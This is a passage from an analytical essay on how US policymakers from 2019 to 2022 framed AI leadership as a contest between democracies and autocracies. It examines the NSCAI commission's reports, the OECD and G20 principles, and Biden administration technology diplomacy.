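- equitable, with steps to reduce unintended bias;
- traceable, with staff who understand the systems and methods that others can audit;
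- reliable, with defined uses and testing throughout a system's life;
- governable, with the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

None of these principles refers to a political system, although Schmidt said in the announcement that the Pentagon would help ensure that "democracies adopt emerging technology responsibly". An autocracy's generals could accept most of the list out of self-interest, because they also want weapons that work and that they can turn off. Elsa Kania had found that the Chinese military was likely to worry about keeping control of its machines. A democracy's advantage would lie in enforcement, because Congress, courts and journalists can expose an army that breaks its own rules. But that advantage depends on how much outsiders can find out about military AI, much of which is secret.

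### Michael Kratsios and American values

Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, did more than anyone to turn "American values" into a slogan for AI policy. He had been a principal at Thiel Capital, according to Wang's *Adapting to AI*. Unlike Thiel, he put the claim about political regimes first. In an article of 7 January 2020, whose opening appears in the White House's *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020), he described the rise of "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere". He wrote that Americans did not have to choose between technology and their conscience, because they could develop AI that reflected "freedom, human rights and respect for human dignity".

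The article introduced draft principles for federal agencies that regulate companies' use of AI, and the administration wanted those agencies to regulate lightly. VentureBeat quotes Kratsios warning in Paris the previous May that a rush to impose "onerous and duplicative regulations" would "cede our competitive edge to authoritarian governments". Kratsios was using the contest between political systems to argue against regulation, but a supporter of strict privacy law could use it to argue the opposite. Nicholas Wright had done so in 2018, when he urged democracies to limit their own surveillance.

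Americans also disagreed about what their values required. In an interview reported by HSToday, Kratsios named privacy, civil liberties and fairness as American values and contrasted them with Chinese surveillance. When the interviewer asked about San Francisco's new ban on the use of facial recognition by city agencies, he replied that the technology had "certain obvious, important use cases". The European Union had a general law protecting personal data from companies, but the United States had no federal equivalent.

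### The OECD principles and the G20 test

Kratsios was in Paris for the first agreement between governments on principles for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted it on 22 May 2019. *Forty-Two Countries Adopt New OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Price, 2019) lists the signatories as the 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. They agreed that AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable, and that its makers should respect human rights and democratic values. According to EPIC's *OECD to Announce International Standard for AI* (2019), the values they listed include freedom, privacy, equality and internationally recognised labour rights.

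Many people saw the principles as a democratic alternative to China. Kratsios said "likeminded democracies" were committing to principles that reflected their shared values. MIT Technology Review described a "democratic vision for AI" and pointed out that China was not a member and that its use of facial recognition on ethnic minorities seemed to conflict with the principles. But the signatories included Turkey, which Freedom House had rated "not free" since 2018.

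Less than three weeks later, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, met in Japan and endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The G20 works by consensus, so any of the autocracies could have blocked the text. None of them did, which suggests that the stated principles did not divide states by political system. The White House later described the OECD agreement as the first time the United States and "like-minded democracies" had committed to common AI principles, and added in the same paragraph that the G20 "also adopted these principles".

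The G20's endorsement was not binding, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*. The G20 (2019) said it "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments on national policy and international cooperation. In a later declaration, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, G20 ministers supported both but promised to advance them "in accordance with national priorities", which left each government free to decide what they meant.

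So the stated principles did not distinguish democracies from autocracies. This does not refute the regime claim, which concerns how states use AI, and China's conduct in Xinjiang did not change when it endorsed the principles. But a government's commitment to human-centred AI, whether made in Washington or Beijing, is almost worthless as evidence of how it will behave. A better test would require governments to do something they have reason to avoid, such as letting independent courts inspect police databases. China would probably fail that test, and some democracies might resist it too.

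The next allied project was the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had promoted as a body to advise governments and companies. The United States was the last member of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to join. It gave China as a reason, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020). In an article of 27 May 2020, excerpted in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), Kratsios wrote that nations faced "a stark choice about what vision of artificial intelligence will prevail". He said the G7 would launch the partnership "together with other democratic countries".

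ETCentric's *U.S. Joins Global Partnership on AI to Check China's Power* reports that the partnership would ask its members to follow the OECD principles. China had already endorsed a version of these principles through the G20, so only its choice of members made the partnership a club of democracies. Even the membership was not strictly democratic. When the partnership started work in June 2020, its founders included Singapore, which Freedom House rated only "partly free".

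## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) wrote the fullest official statement of the view that AI leadership was a contest between democracy and autocracy. Congress created it in August 2018, in section 1051 of the annual defence authorisation act, and it was more than halfway through writing that statement when the Global Partnership on AI started work in June 2020. NSCAI's *Preface* to its final report lists the subjects Congress wanted it to study, including national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, research, the workforce, the risks of military use, and ethics. The commissioners added a comparison of political systems, which Congress had not requested.

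Members of Congress appointed twelve of the fifteen commissioners, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one. Eric Schmidt became chair and Robert Work, who had suggested in 2015 that authoritarian armies would automate too much, became vice chair. Four members held senior posts at companies that sold cloud computing: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for the intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie had been its first head. Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied risks to humanity's survival at Oxford, had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm. Katharina McFarland had overseen weapons purchases at the Pentagon, and Mignon Clyburn had been a communications regulator. The other four, Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths and William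 Mark, came from research institutes and a university.

The commissioners started in March 2019 and sent Congress an initial report in July and NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) in November. They wanted to offer advice before their work ended, so NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included a funding table and draft legislation. In September 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, three groups concerned with the risks of advanced AI, sent the commission joint comments to inform its final report. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) was complete in January 2021. The commissioners approved the final version at a public meeting on 1 March, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

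### From American values to a values competition

In November 2019 the commission treated China's political system as one danger among many. It wrote that China had used AI "to advance an autocratic agenda" and that other authoritarian governments would soon do the same. But it also worried about accidents, criminals, unstable nuclear deterrence and the loss of privacy, and it noted that at least 74 other countries used AI surveillance, "including many liberal democracies". It focused on existing, narrow AI rather than artificial general intelligence. Its last guiding principle was that "the American way of AI must reflect American values".

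The January draft went further, in a passage on technology and values that connected the future of AI to an "enduring contest between authoritarian and democratic political systems and ideologies". The final report added an opening letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, in which Schmidt and Work wrote, "The AI competition is also a values competition." NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* made the future of democracy one of three reasons to act. The table compares the wording of the three reports.

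| Subject | NSCAI interim report, November 2019 | NSCAI draft, January 2021 | NSCAI final report, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's prospects | Has "declared its intent" to lead by 2030 | "Could surpass the United States" within a decade | Has the "might, talent, and ambition" to do so within a decade |
| China's standing | Its firms are "poised to become leaders in applied AI" | Already an AI peer in "some areas" | An AI peer in "many areas" (Schmidt and Work) |
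| What is at stake | "Our national security and economy" | A contest between political systems | Security, prosperity and "the future of democracy" |
| Whose values | Mostly American | American and "liberal democratic" | "Democratic norms and values" |

Some of these differences are matters of emphasis, since a letter and an executive summary have to be punchier than an introduction. But China can hardly have gone from being a peer in some areas to being one in many between January and March. The commission also rewrote the closing passage of the draft's introduction for the executive summary. It now named China as the country determined to surpass the United States, where in January it had written only "a competitor". In January it had expected an advantage for whoever applied AI first, but in March it wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages".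 This is a much stronger claim about power, because a country that is slow to apply AI can speed up, but it may never catch up if its rival's advances keep compounding.

The move from American to democratic values also made it easier to appeal to allies. Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director* reported that "nearly all of our partners" agreed that democratic principles should guide AI, though these partners had chosen to work with the commission.

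Newspapers picked up the contrast at once. The Washington Times (2021) described a competition between Chinese "repression and surveillance" and a vision that "cherishes individual liberty". Schmidt and Work had called China's conduct a chilling precedent for anyone in the world who "cherishes individual liberty"; they were not describing American AI. In the same paragraph, they said that technology had also fuelled "extremism at home" and that nobody should assume it would strengthen democracy.

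### The argument, premise by premise

Taken together, the draft introduction and the final texts contain an argument in five steps.

1. AI will bring enormous economic and military power to the countries that harness it. This is the power claim.
2. Only the United States and China can lead the world in AI, and China may soon be ahead. This is the rivalry claim.
3. A country whose companies run other countries' digital platforms and infrastructure can influence those countries. This extends the power claim to world order.
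4. China is an authoritarian state that uses AI for repression and would use such influence to spread its methods. This is the regime claim.
5. The United States must therefore win the competition, together with other democracies. This is the policy claim.

NSCAI called its opening beliefs about AI's power and the Chinese challenge "convictions", and it spent more effort on what to do about them than on proving them. It argued for AI's power partly by comparing AI to electricity, quoting Thomas Edison's forecast that electricity would "reorganize the life of the world". Readers often accepted this. ASU News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2021), from Arizona State University, called the commission's view of AI as world-altering "not hyperbole". But electricity is an awkward example, because it transformed nearly every country, and the country that led its early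 development did not keep the benefits to itself. The military argument was more direct. NSCAI pointed out that no human operator can fight off a large number of machines that each manoeuvre in fractions of a second, so a country whose enemies use AI this way needs AI for its own defence. This argument holds whatever the enemy's political system, and it requires a good defence rather than world leadership in AI.

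The step about platforms matters most to the framing, because it is the only one that explains how a lead in AI could change other countries' politics. A platform with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and attracts still more users, until a few companies dominate. NSCAI warned that if those companies were Chinese, Beijing could harvest foreigners' data and would have more power to "coerce, propagandize, and shape the world". This is plausible for search engines and social media, where people tend to gather on a few services. It is less plausible for police cameras, because one city's cameras do not become more useful when another city buys them, unless the supplier can pool the data. American experience also counts against the stronger version of the argument, since American companies dominated social media in much of the world during the 2010s and governments in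 Turkey and the Philippines still became more authoritarian.

The commission was unusually explicit about why China's political system mattered. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of the final report, describes Chinese AI companies, investors and researchers as integral to the field's development. "None of this would concern us from a national security perspective," it continues, except that a single-party authoritarian regime leads China and threatens American interests. The commission did not separate these two conditions. Singapore's government restricts political opposition and invests heavily in AI, but it does not threaten the United States, and nobody on the commission proposed to stay two generations ahead of it. The threat to American interests therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the type of regime.

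Another passage in the draft undermines the conclusion. NSCAI expected "most or all governments" to have better AI surveillance soon. States would then differ mainly in how they used the technology and under what rules, rather than in its quality. If that is right, an American lead would do little for a Uyghur in Xinjiang or a journalist in an autocracy that buys its cameras from China. Legal limits would help them more, as would alternatives that protect privacy and that a government could be persuaded to buy. The commission wanted those too, but admitted that Washington had limited influence over how other states govern.

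### Money, chips and deadlines

The commission set out its advice in sixteen chapters, half on defending the United States and half on winning the technology competition. Its main recommendations were these:

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Research | Double non-defence spending on AI research every year, reaching $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Defence and intelligence | Make the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025 |
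| Chips | Spend perhaps $35 billion on American chip-making and stay at least two generations ahead of China |
| Protection | Coordinate export controls on chip-making equipment with allies, and screen foreign investment more closely |
| Staff | Found a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve corps, and admit more skilled immigrants |
| Organisation | Create a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president |
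| Allies | Lead an Emerging Technology Coalition and set up a Multilateral AI Research Institute |
| China | Hold regular high-level talks on science and technology |

The research target implies spending of about $2 billion in 2022 and a sixteenfold increase over the next four years. Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for research "a modest down payment" and expected the federal government to spend hundreds of billions in the years ahead. They compared this spending with President Eisenhower's interstate highways, as Schmidt had done in 2017. For the armed forces, being AI-ready meant shared digital infrastructure, staff who understood the technology, faster purchasing and new ways of fighting. Transformer notes that the commission also wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The reserve corps resembled one that Work had proposed in 2017.

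The case for the chip money was mostly geographical. Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. According to the draft, the United States had made 40 percent of the world's semiconductors in the 1990s and would make 8 percent by 2022. An invasion, a blockade or an earthquake could cut off the supply, which is a good reason to build factories elsewhere. But Schmidt and Work presented the choice as making chips at home or "relying on another country", and that country, Taiwan, was a democracy. If the aim was for democracies to lead together, new factories in Japan or Germany would have served it too.

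In chapter 9, the commission tried to combine competition with cooperation. It rejected a complete break with China as costly and proposed "targeted disentanglement", separating the two countries only in sectors important to security. It also said it did not want a state-directed economy or a copy of China's military-civil fusion. It proposed talks with China to find joint projects on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and to let each side raise complaints about the other's use of technology. The talks would also press China to follow international norms. They are hard to fit into a pure contest between political systems, but they make sense if the two countries share some of AI's risks and benefits.

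Chapter 15 dealt with the international technology order. NSCAI's *The Final Report* summarises the aim as AI that "protects free and open societies" and supports prosperity and the rules-based order. The coalition would promote democratic norms, defend the integrity of technical standards, coordinate investment in digital infrastructure abroad, and help members resist authoritarian influence. The commission said in the draft that it did not want a "fragmented digital world", and it hoped to offer other countries a choice of suppliers. Offering that choice was the most practical answer to the fear that China would export its methods, since a government that can buy only Chinese equipment cannot choose a system with better privacy protection.

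The commission did not settle which countries could belong to a democratic coalition, however. Bajraktari found willing partners "from New Delhi to Tel Aviv to London". India already had a record of shutting down the internet, and Freedom House downgraded it to "partly free" two days after the commission approved its report. A coalition that needed India as a counterweight to China could not be very strict about how its members used technology.

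The commission also wanted the United States to set an example at home. Chapter 8 of its final report covered privacy, civil liberties and civil rights in the use of AI for national security. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), the commission proposed that government AI be subject to risk and impact assessments, audits and tests, and that people have ways to challenge decisions that harmed them. The firm thought that extending these rules to private companies would significantly affect the development of AI. The commission also called for more public transparency, stronger oversight and a task force on privacy and civil rights. These proposals made the talk of democratic values more specific, because a country that adopted them would differ from China in ways that outsiders could check, which was not true of the principles China had endorsed at the G20.

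### Commercial interests and closed meetings

Critics objected to the commission's membership. Transformer describes it as stacked with people from the technology industry. In November 2020, while the commission was preparing its draft, the CIA awarded a large cloud computing contract to five companies. Four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, employed commissioners. The commission then recommended that the intelligence agencies adopt AI in all aspects of their work and that the government pay for a national research infrastructure that included cloud computing, both of which would bring these companies business.

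One defence of the appointments is that Congress wanted people who understood AI, and in 2018 most of them worked for companies with a commercial interest in it. Some of the commission's recommendations also went against business interests. Export controls on chip-making equipment reduce American manufacturers' sales, and audits of government AI make it harder to sell AI to the government. Elsa Kania and human rights groups, who had nothing to sell, had also reached alarming conclusions about China from Chinese documents and software. The commissioners' interests are a reason to be sceptical about the amount and urgency of the spending they recommended, but have little bearing on whether China was using AI to repress people.

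The commission's meetings were closed at first. EPIC, an American privacy group, sued in September 2019 for access to its records and meetings. In December, a federal judge ruled that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020, the judge ruled that it also had to follow the law on open meetings of advisory committees. The commission held its first public plenary session the next month, after it had written its interim report and first set of recommendations in private.

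NSCAI's *Working Group Summaries of Conclusions* (2020), released in July 2020, is heavily redacted. One working group, on keeping American leadership in the use of AI for national security, met for nine hours in September 2019. Another group's list of tasks for the staff is redacted except for little more than instructions to find experts, look into working with a commission on cybersecurity, and "develop success stories about federal funding of basic research". That last instruction suggests that some of the staff's work was advocacy, which is normal for a commission that wants Congress to spend money.

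In its preface, NSCAI said it had tried to offer "full transparency" but did not mention the lawsuit. By then it had held five public plenary sessions totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages of records and published over 700 pages of drafts. That is a good record for a body dealing with secret information, though the commission had fought in court against some of the obligations that produced it. The redactions make it impossible to tell who argued for describing AI as a contest between political systems, or whether anyone on the commission objected.

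### Measuring China's lead

The commission's main forecast was that China might overtake the United States in AI within ten years, but the evidence for it was thin. In the draft, NSCAI supported the forecast with one source, a 2019 index of countries' AI capacity by the news organisation Tortoise Media, which ranked the United States first. For the claim that China was already a peer in some areas, it cited an August 2020 article by the political scientist Graham Allison and the commission's own chair, Schmidt.

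NSCAI had given more evidence in its interim report. Chinese spending on all research and development, it wrote, had grown thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015 and would probably pass American spending within a decade. It also cited a study predicting that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10 percent of AI papers in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025. These are reasonable grounds for expecting China to catch up in research, but they do not show that it would lead in chips, products or weapons. The spending growth is also measured from 1991, when China was very poor.

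In the commission's defence, chapter 9 acknowledged that the leading indexes generally placed the United States ahead, and cautiously gave China a "reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation. A government can have good reason to prepare for an event it doesn't think likely, but only in proportion to the risk. The letter and the executive summary, which most busy readers would see first, described the threat without mentioning the indexes.

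*‘Winning the Technology Competition’* (Retzmann, 2024) treats the race between the United States and China as a narrative that people construct partly by comparing the two countries' power. The chapter, which takes its title from the second half of the commission's report, examines the narrative's political effects and three of its elements: the newness of AI, the competition for leadership, and the dynamics of a race. It appears in a book edited by Müller, Albert and Langer (2024) about how comparisons between states produce knowledge, become politically relevant and shape security policy.

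The commission's target of staying two generations ahead of China in chips depended on Chinese progress as well as American. The United States could miss it even if American chips got better every year, because Chinese ones might improve faster. It could also meet the target without making any progress if export controls held China back. A target of making chips of a certain quality by a certain year would have depended only on what American factories produced. Once officials adopt a relative target, every Chinese advance counts as an American loss, so the claim of rivalry becomes true of the policy even if it was doubtful as a description of the technology. The choice of measure also affects how urgent the problem seems. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 index had put the United States well ahead, but a chart of growth rates from the same period would have shown China growing much faster.

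The narrative had a factual basis. China was investing heavily in AI and wanted to lead by 2030, and the commission cited a translation of China's 2017 plan. But treating a set of uneven measurements as a single race with one winner needs justification, and the commission made it harder to justify by writing that the race for AI supremacy was "not like the space race to the moon", which had a finishing line.

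### Autonomous weapons

In its interim report, the commission took no position on lethal autonomous weapons, saying it wanted to hear the different sides first. By 2021 it had decided against a ban, calling a global prohibition "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States". It argued that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorised their use, and it had confidence in the Pentagon's existing reviews. In the draft it had also said that more precise weapons might kill fewer civilians.

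*The Nation* saw this as part of a broader recklessness. Its article *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* complained that the press had paid little attention to the report while senior officials of both parties were reading it with admiration. The danger is real, because each side's faster weapons give the other a reason to let machines decide sooner, and a malfunction could then start a war that nobody chose.

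The commission recognised this danger and proposed some remedies. It asked the government to state publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. It also proposed talks with competitors about AI and crises, and international standards for testing. These proposals are sensible, but they seem inconsistent with its view that a ban on autonomous weapons was not feasible. A ban would be hard to verify, because the difference between a drone that a pilot controls and one that attacks by itself may lie only in the software. A promise about nuclear command systems is just as hard to verify, and is attractive mainly because every government has an interest in keeping it.

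Here too the commission relied on the regime claim. It worried that China and Russia would not follow the "rigorous testing and ethical code" of the American military. Its main evidence about Russia was that the country had "irresponsibly deployed" autonomous systems in Syria. The source it cited was an article about technical faults that combat tests had revealed in an unmanned mini-tank. That shows Russia was willing to use unreliable machines. But the commission's example of autonomous weapons spreading was Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia, in which Azerbaijan used Turkish drones and Israeli munitions that loiter over a battlefield until they find a target. Israel is a democracy and Turkey an American ally, and neither China nor Russia had helped these weapons spread.

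### Surveillance abroad and intelligence at home

The commission condemned Chinese surveillance while urging American intelligence agencies to adopt AI as fast as possible. It thought intelligence would gain more from AI than any other part of national security. It looked forward to machines that would "sift troves of data amassed from all sources", find connections that human analysts had missed and perhaps prevent the next terrorist attack. It had in mind "foreign and domestic terrorists operating within our borders" as well as enemies abroad. According to VentureBeat, the commission wanted the agencies to automate many of their tasks by 2030.

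Software that searches everyone's data for a terrorist can also search it for a dissident. The commission argued that the difference lies in the purpose of the search and the rules that govern it. It noted in the draft, citing Steven Feldstein's index, that democracies also used AI surveillance, and that such tools had legitimate uses. It also warned that in states already moving away from the rule of law, these tools could "tip the scales toward further democratic backsliding". It did not suggest that the United States might become one of those states, although the commissioners were finishing their work just after a mob had attacked the Capitol to overturn an election.

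This answer is consistent with the regime claim, but its strength depends on the rules. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. An appeals court held in 2015 that the programme was illegal, and Congress ended it. An American court could therefore restrain a spy agency in a way that no Chinese court could, but only after a leak had made the programme public. The commission was right to recommend stronger oversight, but its executive summary set a 2025 deadline for the agencies to adopt AI and no deadline for the oversight.

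### What Congress enacted

NSCAI wrote that Congress had already put a number of its recommendations into the defence act for 2021, which became law on 1 January that year, two months before the commission's final report. The act set up a task force to plan a shared national resource of computing power and data for AI researchers, an idea that the commission and Stanford University had both promoted. It also authorised grants for chip factories but did not fund them.

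Congress provided the money in August 2022 through the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $39 billion for chip manufacturing, close to the commission's figure, and a tax credit for new plants. But the commission was one influence among several. Senators from both parties had introduced a bill for such grants in June 2020, and a shortage of chips for cars had since given Congress another reason to act. The same act confirmed a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, which did some of what the commission had wanted from a separate National Technology Foundation. The clearest legislative success for the ideas in chapter 8 came in December 2022, when Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act as part of another defence bill. The act required officials to consider the commission's advice on responsible AI when writing rules for government agencies, including rules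 on privacy and civil rights.

By the end of 2022 Congress had not enacted the yearly doubling of research funding, the Technology Competitiveness Council, the Digital Service Academy or the civilian reserve corps. Legislators were more willing to pay for factories in their states than to admit more immigrants, and they had dropped an attempt to make green cards easier to get for foreigners with advanced science degrees, although the commission had called the shortage of skilled people the government's most conspicuous problem with AI.

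Other recommendations needed no new law. The Biden administration imposed its own controls on chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, more than three years after the commission had suggested asking China for such a commitment. The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, led by Bajraktari. It calls technology the "key battleground" between the United States and China and says the future of democracy is among the things at stake.

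## Democracies against autocracies in Biden administration technology policy, 2021–2022

While the commission was still writing its report, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed an organisation that could put a similar idea into practice. Cohen ran Jigsaw, a Google unit that worked on online threats to open societies, and Fontaine headed CNAS. In *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), they wrote that technology had seemed to favour democracy in the early years of the internet, but that autocracies had since caught up. They said China had passed the United States in facial and voice recognition, 5G mobile networks, digital payments and commercial drones. They thought the United States was still ahead in AI and chip production, but that China had a better overall strategy for using both. The democracies' advantage, they wrote, was their long practice in working together.

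Cohen and Fontaine wanted twelve "techno-democracies" to form a group called the T-12: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. Fontaine presented the plan at an event that CNAS held a week later (CNAS 2020). CNAS also published its own plan, which proposed eleven core members (CNAS 2020). It left out India, Israel, Finland and Sweden and added Italy, the Netherlands and the European Union. Membership evidently depended on what a country could contribute as well as how it governed itself. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and India offered a huge market despite its internet shutdowns.

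The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise* objected that such a small club would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where Chinese technology was competing for customers. Stopping China's methods from spreading and keeping advanced chip-making tools from China need different coalitions. Excluding the swing states is a serious problem for the first aim but matters much less for the second, because only a few countries make the tools.

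The Biden administration never created a T-12, but people who had worked on such plans joined it. In mid-2020 the Alliance for Securing Democracy (2020), an American research group, convened 30 experts, including Fontaine, to write a strategy for countering autocracies outside the military sphere. Avril Haines, who co-chaired the group, became Biden's director of national intelligence. Two other members joined the National Security Council staff, Kurt Campbell to cover Asia and Tarun Chhabra to cover technology.

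### Biden's contest over which system works

Joe Biden himself applied the contrast between democracy and autocracy to more than technology. In *Remarks by President Biden at the 2021 Virtual Munich Security Conference*, Biden (2021) told European allies on 19 February that the world was at an "inflection point" between those who thought autocracy was the best way to meet the problems of the age and those who understood that democracy was essential. In *Biden’s ‘inflection point’ for democracies poses historic challenge for the US*, a sympathetic Atlantic Council commentary, Kempe (2021) pointed out that Biden had deliberately used the phrase three times. In March, at his first press conference as president, Biden counted Xi Jinping among the leaders who believed that autocracy was the wave of the future.

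Biden presented the contest between democracy and autocracy mainly as one over performance. He wanted to show that democracies could still "deliver for our people", which they could do by ending the pandemic or raising wages, even if China prospered too. The commission, by contrast, had treated a Chinese lead in AI as a danger in itself. At Munich, Biden mentioned AI only once, saying that democracies must shape the rules for AI and other technologies so that these were used to help people rather than hold them down. He also rejected a return to the "rigid blocs of the Cold War" and wanted to cooperate with rivals on disease and climate change.

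Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, combined the two arguments on 13 July at the commission's technology summit in Washington. Sullivan (2021), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission*, began with Biden's April speech to Congress about whether democracy or autocracy could best deliver for citizens. He then said that Biden believed "making technology deliver is critical to making sure that democracy delivers". If so, the contest over which system works better is partly a contest over technology.

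The connection is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the policy claim. A government can use technology well without leading the world in it. Denmark and New Zealand don't lead in any major digital technology, yet both are among the best-governed countries in the world. To conclude that democracies must stay ahead, Sullivan also needed to show what autocracies would do with a lead.

Sullivan described the digital revolution as a series of waves. In the first, people expected the internet to spread democracy. In the second, "the authoritarians struck back". China built its internet censorship system, founded companies that came to lead in telecoms, chips and genetics, and later covered its cities with cameras. Meanwhile, the American share of the world's chip-making capacity, more than 35 percent in 1990, fell by two-thirds. Sullivan wanted democracies to start a third wave, in which technology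 would support their values and institutions. Otherwise, he expected surveillance systems to spread around the world, disinformation to become automated, and rivals to use their control of supply chains for coercion.

Sullivan was more careful than many earlier speakers. He said that none of China's surveillance systems "operates seamlessly" and that American complacency was partly to blame for China's gains. The week before, Biden had signed an order to increase competition in the economy, and Sullivan presented its closer scrutiny of mergers as good for national security because American technological leadership depended on "competition, not on concentration". Michael Kratsios had used the Chinese threat to argue for light regulation, while Sullivan used it to argue for stricter regulation of mergers.

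### Blinken and Austin at the commission's summit

Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told the same audience that "democracies have to pass the tech test together". His *Address to the National Security Commission* (Blinken, 2021) listed six areas of work, including cyberattacks, technical standards, an open internet and keeping the American lead. He thought democracies had to make a positive case for their own approach to technology and live up to it, as well as condemn what China and Russia did with technology. He admitted that democracies disagreed with one another about privacy, trade and the moderation of online content.

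Blinken's best example came from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for communications standards. Some countries had proposed norms that would have allowed uses of facial recognition that threatened human rights, and American diplomats had organised governments and companies to stop them. By his account, a coalition rather than a lead in AI defeated the proposal. C4ISRNET's *Global leaders seek new technology partnerships to counter threat posed by China* (2021) quotes Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, as saying that "embedded in technology standards often come a country or society’s values." This is not true of every standard, and a format for a charging cable is one exception. But a common format for police face databases that includes a field for ethnicity makes it easier to search for a minority.

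Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon measures itself. According to VOA's *Pentagon Racing to Stay Ahead of China in Artificial Intelligence*, he said China's leaders intended to be "globally dominant in AI by the year 2030" and talked about using AI for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. "Dominant" was stronger than anything in China's 2017 plan, and the United States was also developing AI for cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Austin argued that the two countries would differ in how they went about it. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'* (2021) quotes him as saying that the United States would "compete to win" but "do it the right way", so that its use of AI reinforced democratic values. *Defense Secretary Austin calls for ethical AI development* (Adamczyk, 2021) reports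 his promise not to cut corners on safety, security or ethics.

Austin acknowledged that those two aims were in tension, because legal and ethical reviews take time. His standards for responsible AI were the five principles the Pentagon had adopted under Donald Trump. On this subject, the two administrations differed more in tone than in policy. Biden officials spoke much more about democracies as a group and put more effort into organizing joint projects among them.

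### The Trade and Technology Council

The administration set up many smaller arrangements instead of one alliance of techno-democracies. Sullivan called this approach "modular" and said many allies preferred it. The largest arrangement was the Trade and Technology Council, in which the United States and the European Union would coordinate policy. It first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021 and set up ten working groups, on subjects including technical standards, export controls and the misuse of technology.

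The White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021) has an annex on AI, in which the two sides said they had "significant concerns that authoritarian governments are piloting social scoring systems" to control people on a large scale. They did not name China, and "piloting" was more accurate than the White House's 2017 claim that China already rated its citizens' loyalty. The two sides opposed any use of AI that violated human rights, wherever it took place, and the European Commission had already proposed a law that would ban social scoring by public authorities in the EU.

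The annex says that autocracies use AI in dangerous ways, but not that democracies must therefore stay ahead in it. It proposes work on methods for testing AI, work on technology that protects privacy, and a joint study of how AI will affect jobs. Another annex, on export controls, comes closer to saying that democracies must stay ahead. It expresses concern about the "civil-military fusion policies of certain actors". That concern is about security, and the annex brings in human rights mainly in connection with surveillance equipment.

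Nietsche (2021), in *Key takeaways from the inaugural EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council meeting*, found that the meeting set priorities but produced few specific policies. Both sides had insisted on keeping their freedom to regulate, which mattered because the EU was preparing new rules for American technology companies. The council still got European and American export control officials talking regularly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when the two sides had to write restrictions on technology exports quickly.

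### The Summit for Democracy and the Blueprint

Biden invited about 110 governments to an online Summit for Democracy on 9 and 10 December 2021. Sullivan had said that technology would be high on the agenda. The main results were an effort to bring human rights into export controls, which the United States announced with Australia, Denmark and Norway, and support for technology that protects privacy, such as software that learns from hospital records without revealing any patient's file. These projects addressed digital authoritarianism directly, by restricting the sale of tools for repression and developing alternatives to them, and neither required the United States to be ahead of China in AI.

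The summit's guest list was a problem because Biden invited Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all of which Freedom House rated "not free", but not Singapore, which it rated "partly free". Before the summit, writers in *Foreign Affairs*, excerpted in Democracy Digest's *A ‘multilateral democratic counterweight’ to digital authoritarians*, said that such efforts had some merit but were "defensive and reactive". At worst, the efforts might turn into "diplomatic busywork", because democratic governments disagreed so much about technology.

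The administration's most detailed statement about AI and democracy concerned the United States itself. On 4 October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It set out five protections that people should have when an automated system affects them:

- the system should be safe and effective;
- it should not discriminate;
- it should protect their data;
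- they should know that it is in use, and why it reached its result;
- they should be able to turn to a human being instead.

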